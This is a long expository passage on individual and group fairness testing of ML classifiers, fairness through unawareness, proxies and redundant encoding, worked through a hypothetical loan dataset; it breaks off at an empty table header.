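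Akash and colleagues compared their method with Fairify, an earlier verifier that uses a different kind of solver. They ran both on 20 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, trained on the Adult data or on records from a bank's marketing campaign. Their method found more discriminatory instances than Fairify in 17 of the networks, including five in which Fairify found none.

They also describe two of the bank networks as certified fair, but in their own results Fairify found an average of 0.6 instances in one and 8.4 in the other. They acknowledge that their certification depends on a time limit and on the starting point. An auditor should therefore check that the solver finished, since failing to find a pair within the time limit does not prove that none exists.

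Even a completed proof rules out only differences larger than the tolerance, which was 0.05 here, so a lender's model that adds 0.04 to every Green applicant's score would pass.

### How many outcomes one person could receive

Once the solver finds a pair, Akash and colleagues use it to start a search for the person whose versions, which differ only in protected attributes, fall into the most groups of scores. They count the groups for one person and then move to others, sometimes accepting a lower count so that the search doesn't get stuck. This method, simulated annealing, did little better than a random walk, and over four hours its average maximum was never more than one group higher than the random walk's.

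Counting outcomes adds information that a count of instances misses. The annealing search found an average of 18 discriminatory instances in one census network and 2,072 in another, but the largest number of groups for one person was almost the same, averaging 16.5 and 16.9. An auditor who looked only at the number of instances would probably dismiss the first network, even though a few people's scores depend heavily on their protected attributes.

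### What a count measures

The total number of instances says as much about the search as about the model. Du and Chen's results for a single type of network on the Adult data, with gender protected, show how much the choice of tool matters:

| Search tool | Discriminatory instances per 10,000 generated inputs |
|---|---|
| symbolic execution | 2,260 |
| ExpGA | 2,670 |
| ADF | 2,720 |
| NeuronFair | 3,250 |
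| NeuronFair with CausalFT | 3,610 |

None of these figures estimates the causal discrimination score, because the tools select inputs that are likely to be discriminatory. The totals also depend on the search budget. For one census network, Akash and colleagues found about 23 instances with the solver alone and 1,927 in a four-hour annealing search. Totals for two models are comparable only if the auditor used the same tool, budget and input domain for both.

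The total number of pairs found is also a poor measure of the size of the effect. A tool that searches close to the decision boundary can keep finding pairs until its budget runs out, whether being Green adds 0.04 or 0.20 to an applicant's score. The larger effect widens the band of scores where pairs occur, but a good search may find thousands of pairs in either case.

Many of the people in these pairs could not exist, even setting aside philosophical doubts about changing only someone's race. Akash and colleagues try every combination of protected values and use rules of thumb to exclude some impossible ones, but they acknowledge that some unrealistic people remain. A large count may therefore come mostly from inputs that the model will never receive.

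Xiao and colleagues designed Latent Imitator to answer this objection. They train a generative network on real records until it can turn a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic record. They label many such records with the tested model's decisions, then fit a flat boundary between the approved and refused latent vectors:

*w* · *z* + *b* = 0

Here *z* is the latent vector, and *w* and *b* are the fitted values. The tool moves a random vector straight to this boundary and tries a point on either side in case the real boundary is slightly elsewhere. It converts all three points into records and checks whether changing the protected attribute changes the decision.

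Compared with six earlier methods, Latent Imitator found 9.42 times as many instances on average and scored 19.65% higher on naturalness. Naturalness means statistical similarity to the original data, so a high score doesn't guarantee that every record is possible. The tool generates only one record in each pair and creates the other by changing the protected attribute, which can make a realistic record unrealistic.

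CausalFT instead requires one member of each pair to come from the test data, so that the non-protected values belong to a real person. This seems safer for an audit, although it can miss realistic profiles that are not in the data.

### Using the pairs to correct the model

Developers can add the discriminatory pairs to the training data, with the same label for both members, and retrain the model. Xiao and colleagues reported improvements of 46% and 33% on two measures of individual fairness. Du and Chen retrained a five-layer network on the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute. The share of discriminatory instances in a new search fell by 21.9 percentage points, and accuracy fell by about 5 points.

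Akash and colleagues got much less consistent results. Of the 18 networks they retrained, 12 had fewer discriminatory instances afterwards and six had more. In one bank network, retraining reduced the number from 1,608 to 264 but made the worst case more severe, with the largest number of outcome groups for one person rising from six to nine.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged but stops it from deciding cases where discriminatory pairs are common. *Fairness Invariants* labels each pair of applicants by whether the model's two decisions agree, then trains a decision tree to predict the label. The branches that lead to disagreement become rules, and a person decides the case of any applicant who matches one.

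One test ran a hiring program on 30,000 simulated applicants. The program considers only college rank (lower is better) and years of experience. In the simulation, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to an applicant's rank. The program hires someone with a rank of 15 and 12 years of experience, but rejects the same person if a change of ethnicity raises the rank to 20. The search found 2,250 such cases. The tree produced 97 rules that covered 98% of them, and applying the rules left two.

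Those 2,250 cases count as discriminatory only if college rank is allowed to change with ethnicity. The program never receives ethnicity as an input, so it has no discriminatory pairs under the strict definition.

In neural networks trained on the Adult and bank data, the rules reduced discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%. Some of this reduction comes from the model making fewer decisions, so the benefit depends on who decides the referred cases. In the loan example, the rule would be "low income", and half of the applicants would go back to the lender's officers, whose decisions caused the problem.

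Retraining doesn't establish which member of a pair received the right decision either. Du and Chen give the invented member the label of the real one. Suppose the lender does this for all 500 low-income applicants, using the officers' decisions as labels. In North, this adds 200 approved Purple copies of the 200 approved Greens, and 50 refused Green copies of the 50 refused Purples. Each group then has 200 approvals and 50 refusals in North, and 50 approvals and 200 refusals in South.

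A classifier that follows the more common label will approve low-income applicants in North and refuse them in South, whatever their group, so it has no discriminatory pairs left. But it approves 90% of the Greens and 60% of the Purples, because most of the Greens live in North.

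## Why deleting the attribute passes the test and leaves the disparity

The lender could have gotten the same decisions as that last classifier without searching for pairs, by deleting the group column from the original loan file and training on income and district. A model that doesn't receive the protected attribute is called a blind model, and the policy of treating such a model as fair because the attribute is missing is called fairness through unawareness.

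A blind model can't have a discriminatory pair. Write an input as *x* = (*c*, *a*), where *c* stands for all the non-protected values and *a* for the protected ones. A blind model's decision depends on *c* alone, so *D*(*x*) = *f*(*c*) for some function *f*. By the first condition of the definition, the two members of a pair have the same *c*. Therefore

*D*(*x*) = *f*(*c*) = *D*(*x′*)

and the third condition, that the two decisions differ, always fails. With no discriminatory pairs, the causal discrimination score is zero. The flip rate is also zero, and so is the difference between the two scores if the model outputs scores, however strict the auditor's tolerance.

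The proof holds for any *f* and any labels, so a lender who used a map of where Purples live to choose which districts to refuse would also score zero.

The converse is also true. If an exhaustive search finds no pairs, the decision never changes with *a* when *c* is fixed, so a programmer could rewrite the model without using *a*. The pair test therefore checks whether a model behaves like a blind one. This is useful to know about an aware model, but a blind model always passes.

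### The blind loan model

Without the group column, the classifier sees only four kinds of applicant:

| Income | District | Greens | Purples | Officers' approval rate | Blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | North | 200 | 50 | 100% | approve |
| high | South | 50 | 200 | 100% | approve |
| low | North | 200 | 50 | 80% | approve |
| low | South | 50 | 200 | 20% | refuse |

The classifier can't tell Greens and Purples apart any more, so it matches the most labels by approving all 250 low-income applicants in North and refusing all 250 in South.

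The blind model approves 450 of the 500 Greens (90%) and 300 of the 500 Purples (60%). Its group gap is 30 points, down from 50 for the aware model, and its causal score is 0%, down from 50%.

Both models approve 750 people. When the column is deleted, 50 Purples in North gain loans and 50 Greens in South lose them. The other 200 low-income Purples are still refused. The blind model still matches the officers' decisions in 90% of cases, so the lender could easily regard it as accurate and as having passed a fairness test.

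The earlier decomposition of the gap shows why the test finds no discriminatory pairs in the blind model. All 30 points of that model's gap come from the groups' different mix of incomes and districts, whereas the aware model's 50 points all came from discriminatory pairs.

The group score of Galhotra and colleagues also misses the gap if the auditor computes it over all possible inputs, because the score then can't exceed the causal score. The blind model approves three of the four possible inputs in each group. The gap appears only among the real applicants, because Green and Purple applicants live in different places.

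### How other features take over the attribute's effect

In a regression, we can calculate exactly how much of the deleted attribute's effect a remaining feature picks up. Suppose the aware model is

*y* = α + β*x* + γ*a* + error

where *y* is the outcome, *x* is a non-protected feature, and *a* is 1 for Greens and 0 for Purples. Here β is the effect of the feature among people of the same group, and γ is the difference between the groups among people with the same feature. If *x* is related to group, a second regression can predict *a* from it:

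*a* = κ + δ*x* + error

Substituting this into the first equation gives the blind regression:

*y* = (α + γκ) + (β + γδ)*x* + error

Deleting *a* therefore changes the coefficient on *x* from β to β + γδ. Statisticians call this change omitted-variable bias. The new coefficient is exactly β + γδ if all three regressions are least-squares fits to the same data.

For the low-income applicants in the loan file, *x* is 1 in North and 0 in South. The officers considered only group, so α = 0, β = 0 and γ = 1. Greens make up 80% of these applicants in North and 20% in South, so κ = 0.2 and δ = 0.6. The blind regression has an intercept of 0.2 and a coefficient of 0.6 on *x*, which gives scores of 0.2 in South and 0.8 in North. District, which the officers ignored, now determines which low-income applicants get a loan.

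The extra term can even reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose the officers approved North residents 20 percentage points less often than South residents of the same group, and Greens 80 percentage points more often than Purples in the same district. The blind coefficient on North would be −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.28. The blind model would then score North residents higher than South residents, even though the officers had counted living in North against applicants from both groups.

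Most classifiers are more complicated than this, but a similar result holds for any type of model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define the best aware prediction as E[*Y* | *x*, *a*], the average outcome among people with features *x* in group *a*. It has the lowest mean squared error of any prediction from those inputs. The best blind prediction is E[*Y* | *x*], and by the ordinary rules of probability

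E[*Y* | *x*] = Σ E[*Y* | *x*, *a*] P(*a* | *x*)

where the sum runs over the groups. P(*a* | *x*) is the probability that someone with features *x* belongs to group *a*. The blind prediction is thus an average of the aware predictions for each group, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to that group. For a low-income applicant in North it is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8.

The weights arise because people with the same features belong to the groups in those proportions, so training doesn't need a step that guesses anyone's group. A real model only approximates the formula, probably poorly for combinations of features that are rare in the training data.

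If the features reveal a person's group with certainty, one of the weights is 1 and the blind prediction equals the aware one. If they carry no information about group, everyone gets the same weights. In between, the people unusual for their group gain or lose the most from deletion. For example, the 50 low-income Greens in South get a score of 0.2 because most low-income applicants in South are Purple.

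### How much of the gap survives

For regressions, the surviving share has a simple formula. Let Δ be the difference between the groups' average values of *x*. Let *R*² be the share of the variation in *a* that *x* explains, which for a single feature is the square of its correlation with *a*. The gap between the groups' average scores is

aware gap = βΔ + γ

blind gap = βΔ + γ*R*²

The blind regression in effect replaces *a* with the best linear guess of *a*, and the average guess for Greens exceeds the average guess for Purples by exactly *R*². Among low-income applicants, the correlation between district and group is 0.6, so *R*² is 0.36. Low-income Greens score 0.68 on average and low-income Purples score 0.32, a gap of 36 points, compared with 100 points under the aware model.

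A threshold can make the gap in decisions larger than the gap in scores. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.8 leads to approval and a score of 0.2 to refusal, and the gap among low-income applicants grows from 36 points in scores to 60 points in decisions. Over the whole file, where half of each group has high income, the gaps are 18 and 30 points. The table shows how both gaps change with the share of each group that lives in its main district, which is 80% in the loan file.

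| Share in main district | Gap in average scores | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 60% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 80% | 18 points | 30 points |
| 90% | 32 points | 40 points |
| 100% | 50 points | 50 points |

If the lender instead required a score of 0.85, the blind model would refuse everyone with low income and the gap would disappear, but no Purple applicant would be better off.

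Deleting the attribute can also widen the gap. Suppose the labels record repayment, living in North raises the repayment rate by 50 points, and Purples repay 20 points more often than Greens in the same district. With the loan file's Δ of 0.6, the aware gap is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2, or 10 points in favour of Greens. The blind gap is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.36, or about 23 points. Including the attribute raised the scores of Purples, the lower-scoring group, relative to those of Greens, and deleting it removes most of that increase.

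### How weak proxies add up

A proxy is a non-protected feature, or a set of them, that carries information about a protected attribute. District is an obvious one. A name is another, because a model can often recover a person's gender or ethnicity from it, as Kilbertus (2021) points out in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) uses the term "suppression" for deleting the obvious proxies along with the attribute, and presents it as an answer to the main weakness of unawareness.

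Suppression doesn't deal with many weak proxies. Suppose a lender has 25 yes-or-no features. For each one, 60% of Greens have "yes" and 60% of Purples have "no", and the features are independent within each group. If the groups are the same size, guessing a person's group from one feature is right 60% of the time, only slightly better than tossing a coin.

Now count the yeses and guess Green if there are at least 13. Greens have 15 on average and Purples 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 in each group, so the counts don't overlap very much. The probability of a correct guess is

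Σ C(25, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(25−*k*) ≈ 0.85

where *k* runs from 13 to 25 and C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of 25. More features make the guess better still, and let through more of the deleted attribute's effect:

| Number of features | Correct guesses of group | Share of γ that survives in average scores (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4% |
| 5 | 68% | 17% |
| 25 | 85% | 51% |
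| 101 | 98% | 81% |

Each feature has a correlation of only 0.2 with group, so a lender who deleted every feature with a correlation above 0.3 would keep all 25. Real features overlap, so combining them usually improves the guess by less than this. If all 25 recorded the same fact, the guess's accuracy would stay at 60%.

Even so, the features in real data can together reveal a lot about a protected attribute. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict protected attributes from everything else in the data. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For gender, the AUC was 0.93 in the Adult census data and 0.998 in chest X-rays, which have no gender column to delete.

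### The history of "redundant encoding"

Researchers now call this problem redundant encoding, meaning that the remaining features still contain the protected attribute's information. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini showed early on, in *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008), that removing all the discriminatory attributes isn't enough when other background knowledge is available. They linked this to redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour.

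The longer version of their work, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, includes an example with credit records that don't list race. In one New York neighbourhood, 95% of people have a bad credit class, compared with 25% in the whole city. A census shows that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are Black. Out of 100 residents, only five avoid the bad class. Even if all five are Black, the other 75 of the 80 Black residents have bad credit, so the rate for Black residents is at least

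(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.80 ≈ 94%

An analyst can therefore show, without knowing anyone's race, that Black people in this neighbourhood fare more than three times as badly as the city average. This assumes that the people in the credit records have the same racial mix as the residents in the census. The comparison doesn't show that Black residents fare worse than their white neighbours, who may have equally bad credit. A pair test would find no discrimination between them.

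Dwork and colleagues considered a company trying to hide discrimination, rather than an analyst looking for it as Pedreschi and colleagues had. An appendix to their 2011 paper lists "discrimination based on redundant encoding" as an attack on what they call fairness through blindness. In this attack, the company replaces an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. For example, deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile almost certainly doesn't hide that a man is gay. An informal 2009 study had found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends could reveal that he was gay. Dwork and colleagues add that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if no one knows it exists.

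Hardt and colleagues popularized the usual objection, which is that fairness through unawareness is "ineffective" because of redundant encodings. They define these as ways of predicting protected attributes from other features. A model can use these encodings without anyone intending it, because ordinary training uses whatever helps to match the labels.

But information about group doesn't always produce a gap. In the loan file, district reveals group equally well among high-income and low-income applicants. It makes no difference to decisions about the high-income applicants, because the officers approved all of them.

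### Three sources of a remaining gap

When a model doesn't use the protected attribute, a gap between groups in its decisions can still come from biased labels, real differences between the groups, or proxies that take over the deleted attribute's effect. These causes require different remedies but can produce the same gap.

Label bias is error in the recorded outcomes that disfavours one group. If low-income Purples would have repaid as often as low-income Greens, the officers' refusals are label bias, and deleting the group column corrects none of them. In the loan file, the bias reaches the blind model because district stands in for group. Biased labels can also depend on district directly. Suppose the officers had refused every low-income applicant in South, Green or Purple, because they thought of South as a Purple district. Income and district would then explain every label, so even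 an aware model would make no use of group. It would have no discriminatory pairs, but it would approve 90% of Greens and 60% of Purples with or without the group column.

Even with accurate labels, real differences between groups can produce the same gap. Suppose the labels record repayment, repayment depends only on income, and 90% of Greens but 60% of Purples have high income. A model that approves everyone with high income has a 30-point gap in approval rates. Group doesn't improve the prediction once income is known, so it has no effect for a proxy to take over. Whether the gap is acceptable depends mostly on whether it is acceptable to use income. Discrimination by employers may have caused the difference in income, but a lender can't fix that by changing which features its model uses.

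Finally, proxies can replace an attribute that does help to predict the outcome. Suppose the last column of the original loan file records repayment instead of the officers' decisions. Low-income Greens repaid and low-income Purples didn't, perhaps because the Greens had savings that the file doesn't mention. The labels are now accurate, but the blind model makes the same decisions as before. It uses district as a substitute for group, which was a substitute for savings. It denies loans to the 50 low-income Greens in South because of where they live, although they would have repaid. The best remedy here is probably to record savings. If savings explained all of the difference in repayment, group and district would no longer help to predict it.

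The loan file contains the same numbers whether its last column holds prejudiced decisions or accurate records of repayment, so the lender cannot determine which it has by running a statistical test on the file.

Hardt and colleagues prove a similar result about scores, using two scenarios. In the first, the best score adds a surrogate for group, such as the languages spoken at home, to a feature that is related to group only through repayment, such as financial activity. This looks like profiling. In the second, the best score is wealth, which differs between the groups and directly predicts repayment. Most people would find this more acceptable.

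In both scenarios, 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay, and a given score implies the same chance of repayment. The joint distribution of outcome, group and score is therefore identical. Any test based only on these three variables must produce the same result for both scores, even though only one of them uses a surrogate for group. Looking at the features doesn't reveal which one either, because wealth can equal the sum of the other two features. Telling the scores apart requires knowing what the features mean and what causes what.

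### An experiment with biased labels

Ceccon and colleagues created label bias deliberately, so they knew how much there was. In the data used to develop the models, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged. None of the models received the protected attribute.

The gap in this experiment is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions among people whose true label is favourable. Hardt and colleagues call a gap of zero "equal opportunity". The table orders the datasets by proxy strength, measured by the AUC for predicting the protected attribute.

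| Data | Protected attribute | Proxy strength | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | gender | 1.00 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| Adult | marital status | 0.99 | 36 points | 43 points | 63 points |
| Violent crime rates | ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 points | 39 points | 67 points |
| Adult | gender | 0.93 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
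| Skin conditions | skin type | 0.89 | 9 points | 16 points | 28 points |
| German Credit | age | 0.79 | 7 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | ethnicity | 0.69 | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| Employment (Folktables) | ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

Label bias did much more damage where the proxies were strong, and the weighted average explains why. With strong proxies, the model can lower its predictions for the disadvantaged group without changing them for the advantaged group. With weak proxies, it can't separate the group whose labels are wrong from the other, so it lowers its predictions for both. In the employment data, the advantaged group's rate of correct favourable predictions did fall as the researchers changed more labels.

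These datasets differ in many ways besides proxy strength, so the pattern across eight rows is only suggestive. In a more convincing test, Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute, one at a time, within individual datasets. As they removed more features, the biased labels had less effect on the gap. The decline was steeper in the Adult data, which has stronger proxies, than in the employment data.

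They also tested a fourth possible cause, having too few members of the disadvantaged group in the training data, and it mattered surprisingly little. Even when they removed the group completely, the gap rose significantly in only two cases, from 8 to 21 points for gender in the Adult data and from 1 to 6 points for the X-rays. A lender with biased labels might therefore gain little by collecting more data of the same kind.

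### When deletion is enough

Deleting a protected attribute always ensures that two applicants who differ only in that attribute get the same decision. Two further conditions matter for broader aims.

The group gap is zero if the remaining features, taken together, carry no information about group. The features then have the same distribution in both groups, so anything calculated from them does too, regardless of the threshold or how biased the labels are. The loan file would meet this condition if half of each group lived in North at each income level.

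This requirement is demanding because it applies to the features taken together. Suppose half of each group lives in North and half of each group rents, but Greens rent in North and own their homes in South, while Purples do the opposite. Neither feature alone reveals anything about a person's group, but the two together identify it perfectly. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls a single feature linked to the protected attribute a simple proxy, and a set of features linked to it only in combination a complex proxy.

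If instead the attribute adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are known, there is no effect for proxies to take over. In the regression γ is zero, and in general E[*Y* | *x*, *a*] is the same for every group for a given *x*. Deletion then does not reduce accuracy, and it may prevent a model from picking up a chance difference between groups in a small dataset. But a gap can remain, either because the groups really differ or because the labels are biased in a way that follows another feature, as with the officers who refused low-income applicants in South.

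Outside these conditions, deletion can also discard useful information. In the earlier example based on Phelps's model, a test was more reliable for one group than for the other. An employer who doesn't know which group an applicant belongs to has to give every score the same weight, which is too low for the group with the more reliable scores and too high for the other.

Checking either condition requires data on the protected attribute, so a lender who never collected it can't tell whether omitting it was enough. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that US rules generally keep creditors from collecting an applicant's race, religion or sex. The paper distinguishes fairness through unawareness, where a developer leaves the attribute out on purpose, from cases where the data are unavailable. The resulting model may be the same, but only a developer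 who has the data can measure the gap.

### Unawareness as a rule of process

The main argument for fairness through unawareness is about how a decision is made, whatever the approval rates. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues argue that most research considers only whether outcomes are fair, and that the fairness of the process matters too. On this view, someone refused a loan for being Purple has a legitimate complaint even if Purples overall have a high approval rate. Deleting the attribute removes that particular complaint.

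They ask people which features are fair to use. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) lists three versions of this question as separate measures. People can judge a feature without knowing its effects, assuming it makes predictions more accurate, or assuming it increases the disparity between groups. A developer can then choose a set of features that most people accept. In *Beyond distributive fairness in algorithmic decision making* (2018), the same researchers found that choosing features this way reduced outcome fairness very little on their datasets, but that some loss of accuracy was unavoidable.

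The resulting rule can be stricter than deleting protected attributes. In *Understanding and Accounting for Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a set of slides on bail decisions, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues ask whether it is fair to use the criminal history of a defendant's father. Discrimination law doesn't usually cover this, but many people would object to it.

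Ordinary people seem to think about fairness this way. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), researchers asked participants to write their own fairness criteria for a model. Twelve of them wrote 18 criteria about the process, ten of which simply ruled out certain features. One participant wanted to exclude gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Having a telephone isn't a protected attribute, so this participant went beyond unawareness in the strict sense.

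Unawareness also has practical advantages. Anyone can check it by reading the list of inputs, before the lender makes any decisions. It fits the law on disparate treatment, which, as Kilbertus explains, applies first of all to models that take group membership as an input. Regulation B now covers only disparate treatment, which gives US lenders a strong reason to delete the attribute. Deleting it may not protect them completely, however, because, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, one can argue that a model trained on features carrying the same information still involves disparate treatment.

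One objection is that a list of inputs shows little about how the model uses them. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) criticises the approach of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues for ignoring the model's decision logic and for relying on subjective judgements. The loan example supports the first criticism. People asked whether the lender should use district might well approve, with no way of knowing that district would get a coefficient of 0.6 because the lender had deleted group. Asking them to assume that a feature increases disparity helps, but only if someone has measured the disparity.

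*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes examining a model's logic directly by comparing explanations of its decisions for similar people in different groups. Each explanation lists how much each feature contributed. In one experiment, a model trained on features that were unfair by the earlier standard still had a relatively unbiased process by this measure, which is a fair argument against judging a model by its inputs alone. But the blind loan model would probably pass this test too, because a Green and a Purple with the same income and district get the same decision with the same explanation. The comparison therefore has much the same weakness as the pair test.

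A more basic objection is that serious discrimination can persist even when the process is fair in this sense. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites documented discrimination under race-blind policies in education, housing, credit and criminal justice. It concludes that unawareness is unsuitable where the protected attribute is easy to deduce from other features and credible surveys show that the group faces structural barriers.

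## What makes a feature a proxy, in statistics and in law

A lender that wants to do more than delete the protected attribute has to decide which other features to worry about. Almost any feature carries some information about race or sex, so a rule against every proxy would leave a model with hardly any inputs. Researchers and courts disagree considerably about which proxies matter.

### Capacity and use

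Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes proxy capacity, which is how accurately a feature reveals the protected attribute, from proxy use, which is how far the feature affects the model's predictions. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes a correlation, so it concerns capacity, while "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what a particular model does, so it concerns use. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) base their legal analysis in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* on the same distinction.

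In the loan file, district predicts group equally well at both income levels, but the blind model uses it only for people with low income. If the lender retrained the model on labels that depended only on income, it would not use district. District would still predict group correctly 80% of the time, but the group gap would be zero, so a feature's capacity to predict group is not by itself discrimination.

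Weerts and colleagues make the same point about photographs. A modern classifier could probably predict skin colour from face photographs, but a face recognition system trained on them doesn't necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage.

The simplest way to measure a model's use of a feature is to change that feature, keep all the others fixed and see whether the output changes. This is the pair test applied to district instead of group. In the blind loan model, changing the district changes the decision for 500 of the 1,000 applicants.

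Changing one feature while holding the others fixed can miss indirect effects, because features affect each other. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives heavy weight to years of programming experience and almost none to an applicant's degree subject. Changing only the subject barely affects the score. But students of software engineering start programming earlier, so a different subject would have led to different experience and a different score.

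Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, count these indirect effects. On their definition, a prediction *R* involves no proxy discrimination based on *P* if

P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p′*))

for all values *p* and *p′*. The notation do(*P* = *p*) means that someone sets *P* to *p* and lets everything that depends on *P* change with it.

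Suppose the score is *R* = λ₁*P* + λ₂*X*, where *P* is the proxy, and raising *P* by one unit raises another feature *X* by β. The total effect of *P* on the score is then λ₁ + λ₂β. If λ₂ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, the total effect is zero only when λ₁ is −0.2. Deleting *P* sets λ₁ to zero and leaves a total effect of 0.2. On this definition, a model may have to include a proxy to cancel its influence. Deleting the proxy is enough if it has no effect on the other features.

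It is harder to define what counts as using a feature when decisions are random. Suppose a lender tosses a coin for each applicant, approving those from North on heads and those from South on tails. For any given toss, changing an applicant's district reverses the decision, but everyone has a 50% chance of approval. Tschantz suggests that comparing decisions for the same toss is closer to individual fairness, and comparing the probabilities of approval is closer to group fairness.

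A feature's capacity to act as a proxy also depends on the population and on what other features are available. Tschantz imagines a feature whose correlation with the protected attribute is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. A company that sells one hiring model everywhere would reach different conclusions about whether the feature could be a proxy, depending on which place it examined. The language people speak at home reveals much more about whether they are immigrants when combined with the country they live in.

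Some researchers count a feature as a proxy only if it and the protected attribute each predict the other. At a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, the room someone uses meets this standard. Their locker number doesn't, because it reveals their sex but their sex doesn't reveal the number. The requirement seems too strict for lending, where a model only needs to predict the group from the feature.

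### Features that act together

Complex proxies, which are features that reveal the protected attribute only in combination, are harder to find. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that began admitting girls. Some years later, attendance alone reveals little about a person's sex, but everyone who attended and is above a certain age is male.

An auditor can measure how well a set of features predicts the protected attribute by training a classifier on them, as Ceccon and colleagues did. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one under audit. A simpler model could miss combinations of features that the lender's model detects. For example, a linear model can't represent an attribute that depends on the product of two features.

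Checking every set of features isn't practical, because 25 features have more than 33 million subsets. Even if none of them had any real link to the protected attribute, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 1.7 million. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) instead search inside the model for components that correlate closely with the protected attribute and also influence the output. A component can be a weighted sum of several features, none of which correlates strongly with the attribute on its own.

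Showing that a model uses a complex proxy is also harder. An auditor can easily change one applicant's district, but testing whether a model uses skin colour in photographs requires pictures that differ only in skin colour. Standard tools can show which pixels affect a prediction most, but even if those pixels are in the face, the model may be responding to something other than skin colour.

### Correlation, causation and predictive power

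A feature can have both capacity and use without seeming like a proxy. Suppose a model predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the allele responsible. The allele is more common in some racial groups, so the test result carries information about race, and the model relies on it. Tschantz finds it odd to call the result a proxy for race, because it has much more to do with the disease. It would still count as one under a definition that treats every correlated feature as a proxy.

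Kilbertus and colleagues limit proxies to effects of the protected attribute. In their causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects, and a proxy must be a descendant of the attribute, meaning that a chain of arrows leads from the attribute to it. The auditor chooses which descendants to label as proxies, typically names or languages spoken at home. A practical advantage is that experimenters can change some proxies, as Bertrand and Mullainathan easily did with the names on résumés, whereas nobody can change an applicant's race.

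The requirement excludes some features that an employer could use to discriminate. Tschantz considers an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs, and so prefers applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both low costs and willingness to gather carts, but low costs don't cause the willingness. Willingness therefore isn't a descendant of low costs, though it would serve the employer's purpose well.

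In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) count a neutral practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if the practice is useful at least partly because of that disparate impact. This covers a bank that deliberately uses postcode to avoid Black customers. It also covers a model that uses a feature because it stands in for a protected attribute that helps to predict a legitimate outcome, when the model has no more direct data.

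Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. If the insurer knew each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. If the insurer knew each applicant's race instead, membership would probably predict claims as well as before. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that the model isn't using membership as a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay more as a result.

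An auditor can test this by fitting the model with and without the protected attribute. Among the low-income applicants in the loan file, the coefficient on district is 0.6 when group is left out and zero when it is included, so district is predictive only because it is correlated with group. This test is less reliable for some types of model, such as ridge regression, which gives a feature a coefficient of 1 on its own but 0.5 when an identical feature is included, so each would look like a proxy for the other.

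According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, the US Federal Reserve has used a similar definition, on which a proxy predicts the outcome only through its association with the group. The paper objects that, under this definition, whether a feature counts as a proxy depends on the prediction task. But that may be an advantage, because it would let an auditor call the sickle cell test a proxy for race in a lending model but not in a medical one.

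Prince and Schwarcz's account also helps predict whether more data will prevent proxy discrimination. No other data can fully replace the gene for Huntington's disease, because people with the mutation essentially always develop the disease. In car insurance, sex predicts claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Devices that record sudden stops could eventually measure care directly, and proxies for sex would then add less to a model's predictions. If a job requires tall workers, a model without data on height might infer sex from applicants' viewing habits, but if height were recorded, inferring sex would no longer improve its predictions.

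### Four cases

Whether the feature counts as a proxy in the cases below depends on the account. The last column uses the statistical version of Prince and Schwarcz's account, in which a proxy stops predicting the outcome once the protected attribute is known.

| Feature | Protected attribute | Correlated with the attribute | Caused by the attribute | Predicts only through the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
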